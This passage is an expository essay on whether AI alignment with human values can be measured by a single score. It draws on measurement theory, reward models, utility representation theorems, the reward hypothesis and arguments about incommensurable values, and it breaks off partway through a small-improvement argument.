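# Whether alignment with human values is a measurable quantity

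## What measuring means and what an alignment score claims

Researchers in AI alignment try to make artificial intelligence systems act in keeping with human values. They often report their results as numbers, such as how frequently a model tells the truth, how rarely it helps with a dangerous request, or how many users prefer its answers to a rival's. They go further with an alignment score, a single number for how well a system fits human values, where a higher number means a better fit.

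Whether a number can measure alignment with human values depends partly on AI systems and human values, and partly on what numbers can represent. Measurement theory, which mathematicians, physicists and psychologists have developed since the late nineteenth century, sets out what must be true of a collection of things before numbers can represent some property of them. Its most influential version, representational measurement, defines measuring as assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match observed relations among the things.

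### Length and hardness

Laying two straight, rigid rods side by side, flush at one end, shows whether one is longer or they match. Comparing every pair in a set this way orders the rods from shortest to longest. Two rods can also be placed end to end to make a longer rod, which can be compared with a third. Measurement theorists call this joining operation concatenation and write it a ∘ b.

Units come from concatenation, which for rods means laying them end to end. If a rod is longer than 480 copies of a one-millimetre rod but shorter than 481, its length is between 480 and 481 millimetres. Using shorter copies narrows that range as much as needed. A longer rod gets a larger number, and two joined rods get the sum of their separate numbers. Switching from millimetres to inches changes every number by the same factor, so a rod twice as long as another in millimetres is also twice as long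 in inches.

The traditional Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, placing one mineral above another if it scratches it. The numbers give only the order. The scale has no equivalent of laying rods end to end to add their lengths, since two soft minerals do not add up to a hard one. *From Ordinality to Quantity* notes that the step from 7 to 8 is not the same as the step from 3 to 4. If the minerals had been labelled 1, 2, 50, 51 and so on, the scale would have recorded the same scratches.

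Hardness tests can do more than rank materials. Engineers also press a hard point into a material and measure the dent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention methods by Brinell, Vickers and Knoop that give numbers with meaningful ratios, as measurements of length have. Which conclusions the numbers support depends on which comparisons people have found. So the lack of a unit of alignment today does not show that there could never be one. But a dent and a scratch may not reveal the same property, and a new test of alignment might likewise measure something different from earlier tests.

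### Two theorems and a test for meaning

The rods, together with the relation "at least as long as" and the operation ∘, form an empirical relational structure: a set of things plus observable relations among them. The real numbers with ≥ and + form a numerical structure. Measuring length means finding a mapping φ from rods to numbers such that

φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b, and φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

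A representation theorem proves that a structure meeting stated axioms has a mapping of this kind into the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces this axiomatic method to Otto Hölder's work of 1901. Early theorists used it to prove that an order and a concatenation operation are enough for additive numbers if they behave as they do for rods. David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky extended the method well beyond physics in 1971.

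When a finite set has only an order, two axioms are enough to guarantee that numbers can represent that order. Completeness means that, of any two items, at least one is at least as good (or long, or hard) as the other. Transitivity means that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. To construct the numbers, we group tied items together and give each item the number of groups level with it or below it. If a is at least as good as b, then by transitivity a's count includes every group in b's, so a's number is at least as large. If a is not at least as good as b, then by completeness b is strictly better. Its count includes every group in a's plus its own, so b's number is larger.

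An ordering must satisfy both axioms to be represented faithfully by numbers, because any two real numbers can be compared and "greater than or equal to" is transitive among them. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes a procedure for assigning the numbers when a person ranks items by preference. The first item gets any positive number, a preferred item gets a larger one, a less preferred item gets a smaller one, and an item that falls between two others gets the average of their numbers.

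That procedure leaves a lot of freedom, and a uniqueness theorem specifies exactly how much. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens used this freedom to classify scales. The table below lists his types, except for nominal scales, where numbers serve only as labels. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts AI measurements in the same way, and the last column follows it.

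| Scale type | Rescalings that lose no information | Physical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Mohs hardness | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | A hypothetical capability score from a statistical model of test answers |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, mass | Training time, energy use |

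Scale types matter because they distinguish facts about the things measured from artifacts of the numbers assigned to them. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted rescaling. In their example, today's high is 110 °F and yesterday's was 100 °F. The statement that the ratio of the two is 1.10 is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, where the ratio is 1.15. Ratios of differences, however, are the same in both units. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in Celsius as well.

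For AI, measurement problems usually start with averages. Suppose two systems each take two tests, and a panel grades each test from 1 to 6, where a higher grade means better but not by any set amount. One system gets a 1 and a 6 and the other gets two 3s, so their averages are 3.5 and 3. If we relabel the top three grades as 3.2, 3.5 and 4, the order of the grades stays the same, but the averages become 2.5 and 3. The second system now leads, although the panel's judgements have not changed. Rizza likewise objects that one can manipulate the average of ordinal data at will by shrinking or stretching the gaps between values. The comparison would have held on an interval scale, as Suppes and Zinnes show for the mean temperatures of two months.

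### Outcomes and systems

An alignment score could rest on either of two orderings, which are easy to confuse. A value ordering is the relation "at least as good as" over outcomes or responses, according to some person, group or standard. An alignment ordering is the relation "at least as well aligned as" over AI systems, relative to a stated value ordering. The value ordering determines whether a number can represent human values, and the alignment ordering determines whether a number can represent how well aligned a system is.

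Suppose researchers have perfectly captured one person's values in a complete and transitive ordering of responses, and a function u represents that ordering (utility theorems in economics give the conditions under which such a function exists). Two assistants then answer the same hundred requests. One produces ninety-nine responses near the top of the person's ordering and one near the bottom, while the other produces a hundred decent responses. The function u ranks all two hundred responses but not the two assistants. Ranking the assistants requires an additional rule, such as comparing their average u, their worst responses, or the share of their responses above some threshold, and these rules can disagree. If u is only ordinal, its average is not meaningful. Researchers have proposed several formulas for degree of alignment, and each includes a choice of this kind.

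A value ordering over responses also does not distinguish misalignment from incompetence. An assistant may give poor answers because it can do no better, and most people would hesitate to call that misalignment.

The dependence also fails in the other direction. People whose value orderings have many gaps may still agree that one system is worse aligned than another if it does everything objectionable that the other does and more. So even if values can't be quantified, it may still be possible to rank at least some pairs of systems by alignment.

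Developers of language models already put numbers on responses. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and so build up preference data. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into numbers by assuming that each item a has a positive strength v(a) and that

P(a preferred to b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r = log v.

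A reward model is typically a neural network that computes r from a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the network so that the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.

Suppes and Zinnes prove that such strengths exist exactly when the odds multiply. If people pick b over a two to one, and c over b three to one, they must pick c over a six to one. If they pick c over a only three to one, no assignment of strengths fits, although training will still produce a best approximation. When the condition holds, the data fix v up to a positive factor and r up to an added constant, which is much more information than a ranking. But the ratios of v are odds of a choice, not ratios of value. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without a typing error to the same answer with one, so the model will put a wide gap between the two, though the error hardly matters to anybody.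 Suppes and Zinnes also give six numerical representations of the same data, with differing scale types, and hold that computational convenience is the only objective basis for choosing between them.

If people only compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model's scores also can't be compared across prompts. Adding a different constant to all the rewards for each prompt would fit the data equally well, so a poem with a reward of 4 need not be better than a medical answer with a reward of 3. The constants cancel when two systems are compared on the same prompts, which gives an average preference for one system's responses over the other's. But averaging is only one way to evaluate a system from its responses, and the preference data give no reason to choose it over judging each system by its worst response.

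### What counts as measuring

Not everyone accepts that measuring means using numbers to represent relations among things, so whether an alignment score counts as a measurement can depend on which account of measurement one adopts.

Stevens had the most permissive view. He defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and he counted any consistent, non-random assignment. An alignment score would qualify once someone specified the scoring procedure. So would the number of letters in the model's name, which suggests that the definition is too broad to settle whether alignment is measurable. The physicist Norman Campbell took a much stricter view. He held that fundamental measurement requires concatenation, as when rods are laid end to end, and that sensations cannot be combined this way. Alignment presumably cannot be either, so it would not admit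 of fundamental measurement.

Representational theorists take a middle position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as their central example additive conjoint measurement, a technique that Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It requires only a ranking of combinations, not concatenation. Suppose people rank combinations of temperature and humidity by discomfort. If a rise from one temperature to a second exactly offsets a certain drop in humidity, and a rise from the second to a third offsets the same drop, then the two rises add equal amounts of discomfort and can serve as units. In principle, alignment could be measured the same way, using only rankings of combinations of, say, honesty and caution. The method depends on conditions that may turn out to be false. For instance, which of two levels of honesty is better must not depend on the level of caution.

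The psychologist Joel Michell thinks that researchers have mostly skipped this kind of check. Michell argues that psychometricians, who construct tests of mental attributes, never seriously tested whether those attributes have quantitative structure, and that they adopted a definition of measurement loose enough to disguise the omission. Michell takes numbers to be ratios between quantities, and measuring to be discovering and estimating those ratios. Michell (2020) also argues against the representational theory on the basis of this realist view of numbers. Someone who agrees will want evidence that differences in alignment add up as lengths do, and not only that degrees of alignment can be ordered, before calling any score a measurement.

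Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that psychometrics already contains such tests. Item response theory treats an attribute as a latent variable, something unobserved that shows up in people's answers. In the Rasch model, its simplest version, the log odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a person matched against a question. Researchers hypothesize that the attribute is quantitative, fit the model, and count a good fit as indirect confirmation. This seems a reasonable partial answer to Michell, but a good fit does not show which attribute produced the answers, and with AI systems general capability is an obvious alternative to alignment. Validity in Borsboom's sense requires much more than a good fit. The attribute must exist, and variations in it must cause the variations in test results.

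Model-based accounts of measurement, which philosophers have developed largely by studying standards laboratories, do not require relations among the objects to be observable beforehand. They distinguish an instrument's reading from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object that someone infers from the reading using a model. A benchmark result of 87% is a reading, while the claim that the system is well aligned is an outcome, which has to cohere with background theory and with the results of other instruments. Temperature measurement developed this way. Early thermometers made a rough idea of hot and cold more precise, and the better idea then led to better thermometers. This account probably offers the most hope for measuring alignment, although there is so far little background theory of alignment for outcomes to cohere with.

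In 2015 the philosopher Conrad Heilmann proposed a milder reading of the representational theory, as a library of theorems. On this reading, a modeller doesn't have to show that an attribute satisfies the axioms before using the theory. The modeller can use a theorem to make a vague attribute precise, or can do what Heilmann calls backward engineering, which starts from numbers already in use and works back to the structure they presuppose.

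Rizza thinks that the library image gets the history wrong, because theorists looked for these theorems in response to experimenters' problems, especially in psychology, and that it ignores the parts of the theory that encode observations in numbers without the usual kind of structure-preserving map. Rizza's remaining objection matters in practice, because a finite set of data may still have no numerical representation even if it satisfies every axiom that can be tested on it. Whether a representation exists can depend on whether a system of inequalities has a solution, which someone has to work out algebraically.

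This disagreement changes little for alignment scores. The scores are already in use, so it makes sense to work back to what people assume when they use them. Anyone who assigns systems real numbers, with higher meaning better aligned, assumes that alignment gives a complete and transitive ordering of those systems, because real numbers are ordered that way. Michell would require more than this ordering, while latent-variable and model-based theorists would accept indirect evidence for it. Only under Stevens's definition could a score count as a measurement if no such ordering existed.

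### A measurement theory for AI

Perrier tries to apply this apparatus directly to AI. The paper is an extended abstract that outlines a programme rather than presenting results, and it proves no theorem about any attribute of AI systems. Perrier argues that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory and so produces results that nobody can properly compare. The proposed remedy combines representational measurement with measure theory (the mathematics underlying probability), metrology (the science of physical standards) and psychometrics.

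One suggestion is to declare four things with every measurement: the empirical system, the numerical system, the mapping between them, and the rescalings that preserve the information. A developer who did this for an alignment score would have to state whether a ten-point gain shows how much alignment improved or only that it improved.

Perrier also sorts the things to be measured into five layers. Hardware is at the bottom, where measuring watts and volts poses no special difficulty. Above it come system software, the model with its weights, and the model's behaviour on tasks. Perrier places alignment with human values in the top layer, called contextual or emergent, alongside theory of mind and cooperation among agents. Perrier grants that definitions at this level are still unsettled and that a proper theory must state the axioms that would make such traits measurable, but does not propose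 any for alignment.

Perrier concedes that a system may excel at some tasks and lag at others, so there may be no universal relation of better and worse. A single linear scale for capability might not exist, and partial or multidimensional orderings might have to replace it. Perrier is discussing capability, but the point applies to alignment with little change. One system may be more honest and another more careful with private information, which puts in doubt completeness, the requirement that any two systems can be compared.

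Perrier also lists non-transitive orderings as an obstacle but gives no example. Suppose three tests rank systems A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and one system counts as better aligned than another if it ranks higher on most of the tests. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two tests to one. No assignment of numbers to the three systems can reproduce this ordering.

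## When an ordering of values can be written as one number

A cycle like that one, whether among AI systems or among outcomes, makes it impossible to assign numbers that match the ordering. A value ordering with no cycles and no gaps can usually be written as numbers, but what the numbers mean varies a great deal. Economists and mathematicians have proved a series of theorems about this. The later theorems produce more informative numbers because they assume more about the ordering.

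### Numbers that record only an order

If an ordering of finitely many outcomes is complete and transitive, we can represent it by giving each outcome a number, counting up from the worst. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use the example of a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A customer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The right-hand seat in the front row gets 1, the left-hand seat in the back row gets 2,000, and the seat in row r and column c gets 50r − c + 1.

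Economists call the customer's preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order. The customer compares seats by row first and uses the column only to break ties. No move to the left makes up for sitting one row further forward, yet one number per seat is enough to represent the whole ranking. The formula gives one row as much weight as 50 columns, which is enough because no two seats are more than 49 columns apart.

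Counting fails with infinitely many outcomes, since infinitely many may be worse than a given one. A weighted count still works if the set is countable, meaning that one could list its members as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. A language model's possible answers are countable, because each is a finite string of characters and one can list all the strings from the shortest up. The nth outcome on the list gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and u(x) is the total weight of the outcomes worse than x. The weights add up to no more than 1, so u(x) is always finite. If x is better than y, then y and everything worse than y are worse than x, so u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least y's weight. If x and y are tied, the same outcomes are worse than each, so the totals are equal. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the theorem differently, by going down the list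 and giving each new outcome a number that fits among the earlier ones.

Economists call u a utility function, and at this stage it is only ordinal. Dean, in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, takes someone who chooses Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats and Kit Kats over Lays. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 100,000, −1 and −2. An experiment on such choices could test whether people choose as if they had a utility function, but not whether a Kit Kat has twice the utility of a packet of Lays, because that is true for the first set of utilities and false for the second.

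Fishburn shows that calling every undecided pair a tie can make a person's preferences complete but impossible to represent with one number per option. Suppose you think the right grant for a project is about $1,000. You prefer $955 to $950, but you have no sure preference between either of them and $1,080. If you call both undecided pairs ties, $950 and $955 must each get the same number as $1,080, and so the same number as each other, although you prefer $955.

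Fishburn proves that when strict preferences over a countable set are transitive but leave some pairs unranked, the options can still be numbered so that a better option always gets a higher number. Unranked options can also get different numbers, so a lower number shows only that an option isn't the better of the two. The proof relies on Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that one can always fill the gaps in a partial ranking without creating a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require a person to rank every pair of options, and most decision theorists ask only that the person's preferences could be completed coherently. But there are usually many ways to complete them, and a utility function built on one of these includes rankings that the person never made.

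### A ranking that no number can represent

Suppose that an outcome's safety and helpfulness can each be any real number from 0 to 1, and that someone ranks outcomes by safety, using helpfulness only to break ties. This ordering is complete and transitive, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function represents it.

The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that such a function u exists. At any safety level s, full helpfulness is better than none, so u(s, 0) is less than u(s, 1), and these two numbers are the ends of an interval on the real line. Any higher safety level t is better with no helpfulness than s is with full helpfulness, so u(t, 0) is greater than u(s, 1), and the interval for t lies entirely above the interval for s. There is therefore one interval for every real number from 0 to 1, and no two of them overlap. Every interval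 contains a rational number (a fraction), so we could pair each safety level with a fraction of its own. But the fractions form a countable set, and Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, so this pairing is impossible and u cannot exist.

The tie-breaker can be as simple as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is polite, because Dean's version of the proof in *Utility Maximization 2* uses only two levels of the second criterion. The problem can also arise without two separate qualities. Fishburn ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero and puts the positive number above the negative one when the distances match. This ordering has no utility function either.

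Fishburn also gives the exact condition that such orderings violate. A complete and transitive ordering has a utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable set of options such that, whenever x is better than y and neither belongs to the set, some member of the set ranks between them. Tied options count as one here. The fractions are such a set for the real numbers in their usual order. The safety example has no such set, because each of its uncountably many safety levels would need members of its own.

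Fishburn concedes that the condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation, but easier conditions guarantee it. One applies when options are lists of quantities and more of any quantity is better. It requires that if y is better than x and worse than z, then some blend that is nearly all x is worse than y, and some blend that is nearly all z is better than y. Someone who puts safety first violates this. For example, x might have safety 0.2 and no helpfulness, y safety 0.2 and full helpfulness, and z safety 0.3 and no helpfulness. This person ranks y between x and z, but blending even a little z into x makes it safer than y, and therefore better.

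The theorem is less of an obstacle for a developer with actual data, because every data set and every grading form is finite. If graders score safety and helpfulness from 1 to 100, then 100 × safety + helpfulness reproduces the lexicographic ranking. But the size of the multiplier reflects the design of the form, not how much anybody cares about safety. If the form had allowed a thousand grades of helpfulness, the multiplier would have had to be about 1,000. Another option is to give up real numbers. Rizza describes simple utility functions for the lexicographic plane whose values lie in number systems where one quantity can be infinitely larger than another.

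The combined score ranks every outcome correctly, but the multiplier can make it misrank choices that involve risk. Suppose an assistant could raise its helpfulness by one grade at a 1-in-200 risk of losing one grade of safety. The gamble adds 1 point to the combined score and subtracts half a point on average, so it raises the expected score, but a person who puts safety first would refuse it.

### Gambles and the unit of value

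*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine a ranking of gambles. If x is better than y and y is better than z, y could still be better or worse than an even chance of x or z. The remedy is to ask people about gambles too. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits this idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who noted in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about utilities than their order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

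Their theorem concerns lotteries, which give stated probabilities of stated outcomes. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C. There are four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for lotteries. The other two are new:

- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then for some probability p the lottery pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.
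- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

An ordering of lotteries satisfies all four conditions if and only if some utility function u represents it and gives each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The ordering determines u except for the choice of unit and zero, so u is an interval scale.

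Let A be the best outcome under consideration and C the worst, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Any other outcome's number is its break-even chance, the chance of A that makes a gamble between A and C exactly as good as that outcome. If a person finds B exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If the break-even chance for another outcome, D, is 0.4, then u(D) = 0.4. Continuity guarantees that a break-even chance exists for every outcome between A and C.

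Independence justifies averaging these numbers. In a lottery with an even chance of B or D, it lets us replace B with a 0.7 chance of A and otherwise C, because the person regards the two as interchangeable. We can likewise replace D with its 0.4 chance of A. Only A and C then remain as possible outcomes, and the overall chance of A is half of 0.7 plus half of 0.4, or 0.55. We can reduce any lottery to a single chance of A in this way, and independence also implies that a higher chance of A is better. So ranking lotteries by this chance, which is their average utility, ranks them as the person does.

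An interval scale lets us compare differences. If A is worth 1, B 0.7, D 0.4 and C 0, then A beats B by 0.3 and B beats D by 0.3. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that such a comparison can be stated with lotteries alone. Saying that A beats B by as much as B beats D means that an even chance of A or D is exactly as good as B for certain. Here, both are worth 0.7. The two gaps also stay equal when the scale changes. If we set A at 100 and C at 50, then B becomes 85 and D becomes 70, so both gaps are 15.

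Whether one outcome is "twice as good" as another depends on the scale. An outcome with a utility of 0.5 has half the utility of A on the original scale, but on the new one it gets 75 and A gets 100. C got zero because it was the worst outcome on the list, and adding a worse one would normally move the zero.

These utilities may not measure how good the outcomes are. A utility of 0.7 for B could mean that B is 70% of the way from C to A in goodness. It could also mean that B is only halfway up, but the person dislikes risk and needs a 0.7 chance of A to find the gamble as attractive as B. Both descriptions fit every choice the person makes among lotteries. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, reports that Leonard Savage, who later extended the theory, warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. Quiggin also reports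 that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The decision theorist Peter Wakker thought that using the same numbers as a medium of exchange between players in game theory was no less disputable.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the right quantity for finding out which gambles a person would accept, but it is probably not enough for finding out how much good an AI system's answers do. That would require further evidence, perhaps from additive conjoint measurement or from asking people directly whether one difference in value is larger than another, which Fishburn treats as a separate theory.

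People who put safety absolutely first violate the continuity axiom. Let A be an excellent answer, B a mediocre one and C a disaster, and suppose that someone accepts no chance of C, however small, to get A instead of B. Then there is no break-even point at which a lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B, because A for certain is better than B and any lottery with some chance of C is worse. This person ranks lotteries by the chance of avoiding C and breaks ties by the chance of A. That is a lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers, so Debreu's argument applies again, and no real-valued function represents the ranking of lotteries. The problem arises with only three outcomes, even though the outcomes themselves can easily be numbered in order of preference. Most people accept tiny risks of disaster, for example when they drive to the shops, so a strict priority on safety may be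 rarer than people's descriptions of their values suggest.

### Choices from different menus

The theorems so far start from an ordering, but researchers usually have to infer the ordering from choices. Dean describes the data they would ideally have, which is a record of what a person chooses from every possible menu of options, with more than one choice allowed when options tie. Two consistency conditions associated with the economist Amartya Sen determine whether a single ordering lies behind the record:

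- Condition α: if a person chooses x from a menu, they also choose x from any smaller menu that still includes it.
- Condition β: if a person chooses both x and y from a menu, and chooses y from some larger menu, they also choose x from the larger menu.

For finitely many options, the record fits the maximisation of a utility function if and only if both conditions hold. These conditions express context independence, at least with respect to the other options offered. They produce an ordering in which x is at least as good as y if the person chooses x when offered only those two. The ordering is complete because the person always chooses something.

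Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. If x is among the person's choices from all three, α implies that they also choose x over z or tie the two. If y is among the choices, α implies that they choose y from the pair x and y. They choose x from that pair too, so β implies that x is also among the choices from all three. If z is among the choices, the same reasoning applied to y and z shows that y is too, and therefore x. A similar argument shows that the ordering predicts choices from larger menus.

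Dean gives a case that seems to violate α. A diner offered steak tartare, chicken and frogs' legs picks the steak tartare, but picks the chicken when there are no frogs' legs on the menu. This need not be irrational, because a restaurant that serves frogs' legs may have a better chef, which would make its steak tartare a different option from steak tartare elsewhere. Redescribing the options this way restores α. But a researcher who redescribes the options after every violation can make any record of choices satisfy α, so α no longer works as a test.

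Such a record omits other kinds of context dependence. Dean notes that the notation assumes choices depend only on which options are available, not on the order of presentation, a reference point or the time allowed for thinking. Preference data for language models are further limited if every menu contains exactly two responses. Neither α nor β can then fail, since both compare a smaller menu with a larger one. Paired comparisons can reveal cycles, but not whether adding a third response would have reversed a preference between the first two.

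The name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" is used for two different conditions. Dean uses it for α, while Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, use it for von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Someone might rank lotteries in a way that violates the independence axiom, perhaps because they especially like certainty, and still satisfy both α and β by choosing the top-ranked lottery from every menu.

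### One reward for each step

A reward model gives one number to a whole response. When an agent acts over many steps, researchers often give it a number, the reward, after each step. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If human values count as goals, the hypothesis implies that one number per step can express them.

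Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They model the agent's experience as a history, a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as an ordering of lotteries over finite histories. If the ordering satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and we could define the reward for a step as how much it changes the utility of the history so far. But then the reward for the same step depends on everything that came before, and computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

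For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and t·A be the lottery A with that step put in front of it. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse the difference or change it in a way that depends on which futures they are. If we set the utility of the empty history at 0 and let B be the empty history, the equation becomes

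u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with r(t) = u(t).

So the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. This holds if and only if the four original axioms and the fifth are all satisfied. The rewards are then fixed up to a positive factor, like lengths, though a ratio of two rewards only compares how much better or worse each step is than nothing happening at all. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had derived a similar formula from a more intuitive axiom, memorylessness, under which the steps already taken don't affect how two futures compare. In their formula, γ can be greater than 1.

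Many ordinary values depend on what happened earlier. Whether it is better to give a book to Ann or to Bob may depend on who was promised it. A reward based only on the latest step can't reflect this unless the description of that step includes a record of the promise. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar abstract example from a 2021 paper by Abel and others, in which a designer wants an agent to do opposite things in two situations but doesn't mind which thing it does in which situation. They trace the reward's failure to the fifth axiom. Later work by Abel and others fixes this example by adding information to the state, which seems a fairly mild remedy.

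In another example from the 2021 paper, the designer cares what the agent would do in a situation that it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that policies (rules for choosing actions) are compared only by the histories they produce. This assumption is reasonable for an ordering of outcomes but more questionable for an alignment ordering, since many people would call a system badly aligned if it were disposed to do something terrible in an emergency, even if the emergency never came.

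Preferences that include a limit on harm can violate some of the original four axioms. Suppose a designer wants as much benefit as possible while keeping expected harm at 10 or below. Plan A brings a benefit of 1 and a harm of 5, while plan B brings a benefit of 5 and a harm of 15. The designer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If each plan is replaced with a coin flip between that plan and doing nothing, expected harm falls to 2.5 for A and 7.5 for B. Both are now within the limit, so the designer prefers the flip involving B for its larger expected benefit. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can also violate continuity. A developer could satisfy the axioms by replacing the limit with a fixed penalty for each unit of harm. That would be a different goal, however, because enough benefit would then justify any amount of harm.

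Abel and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes down such a reward function makes the goal obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. They doubt that it always is. Completeness rules out incomparable values, though happiness and justice may be incomparable, and independence rules out some attitudes to risk that seem reasonable. Bowling and colleagues don't claim that the axioms are always appropriate. They note that psychologists have found many departures from the axioms in human behaviour, and reply that a person's goals are distinct from their behaviour in pursuing them. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the goals themselves satisfy the axioms.

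The table lists what each condition contributes to a numerical representation and what remains possible without it.

| Condition | What it contributes | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A higher number always means a better option | One-way numbers on a countable set, or several numbers per option |
| Transitivity | No cycles, so numbers can match the ordering | Verdicts on pairs, with no faithful numbers for options in a cycle |
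| Countable order-dense subset | A utility function even on an uncountable set | A ranking that needs a list of numbers or a larger number system |
| Continuity | A break-even chance for every outcome | Several expected utilities in order of priority |
| Independence | The utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes | Possibly a number for each lottery, but not an average |
| Conditions α and β | One ranking behind the choices from every menu | Choices that depend on the menu |
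| Temporal γ-indifference | One reward per step, whatever came before | A utility for each whole history |

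## Options that cannot be ranked: the incommensurability argument

Completeness is probably the most doubted of the conditions these theorems rely on, and some of its doubters helped build the theory. *Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern, who thought it "very dubious" that the axiom was a suitable idealisation, and the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms.

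The incommensurability argument against alignment scores comes much closer to working when it is about particular options than when it is about values in general. In the general version, which is popular but doesn't work as stated, honesty and kindness have no common unit, so nobody can say how much kindness a given amount of honesty is worth, and therefore no number can represent both.

### Values without a common unit

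*Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, by the philosopher Ruth Chang, separates two ideas that the popular argument mixes up. It calls two things incommensurable if no unit can measure the value of both, and incomparable if no relation such as better, worse or equally good holds between them. Incomparable things must be incommensurable, because a shared unit would let us compare them. But incommensurable things can still be comparable. Justice and mercy presumably have no common unit, yet justice may do more than mercy to keep a state secure and legitimate. Likewise, a policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than one traffic warden's decision to let a driver off.

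Chang thinks that even if two values are incomparable in the abstract, an impressive instance of one is usually comparable with a feeble instance of the other. For example, the happiness of achieving a lifelong goal plainly adds more to a life than the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee. The same goes for honesty and kindness. A curt reply that warns someone about a dangerous combination of medicines is better than a warm reply that leaves the warning out, and we don't need a unit of measurement to see this.

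Values without a common unit can still be ranked on an ordinal scale, as minerals are on the Mohs scale. Chang also holds that incommensurability undermines expected utility theory, because that theory presupposes a cardinal measure. This seems too strong, since von Neumann and Morgenstern derive their unit from rankings of gambles rather than assuming one. But their theorem requires those rankings to be complete, so incomparability would be a problem for it.

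The words "incommensurable" and "incomparable" cause confusion partly because writers use them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that Joseph Raz, whose work made the topic prominent, used them interchangeably.

Chang also insists that every comparison must be made in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. Cheese, for example, is better than chalk with respect to taste. If a developer collects preference data by asking raters only which of two responses is "better", one rater may judge how useful they are and another how polite. The raters are then using two different orderings, so a disagreement between them isn't yet evidence that either ordering contains responses that can't be ranked.

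### A slightly kinder reply

Suppose someone sends an assistant the first chapter of a novel and asks for an opinion. In a frank but harsh reply, the assistant lists everything wrong with the chapter and softens none of it. In a kind but vague reply, it praises the writer's effort and hints that the dialogue may need work. In a slightly kinder version of the vague reply, it adds one warm and truthful sentence about the opening page. Let the covering consideration be how good each reply is as feedback for this writer. The small-improvement argument then has three premises:

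1. The frank reply is not better than the kind one, and the kind one is not better than the frank one.
2. The kinder reply is better than the kind one.
3. The kinder reply is not better than the frank one.

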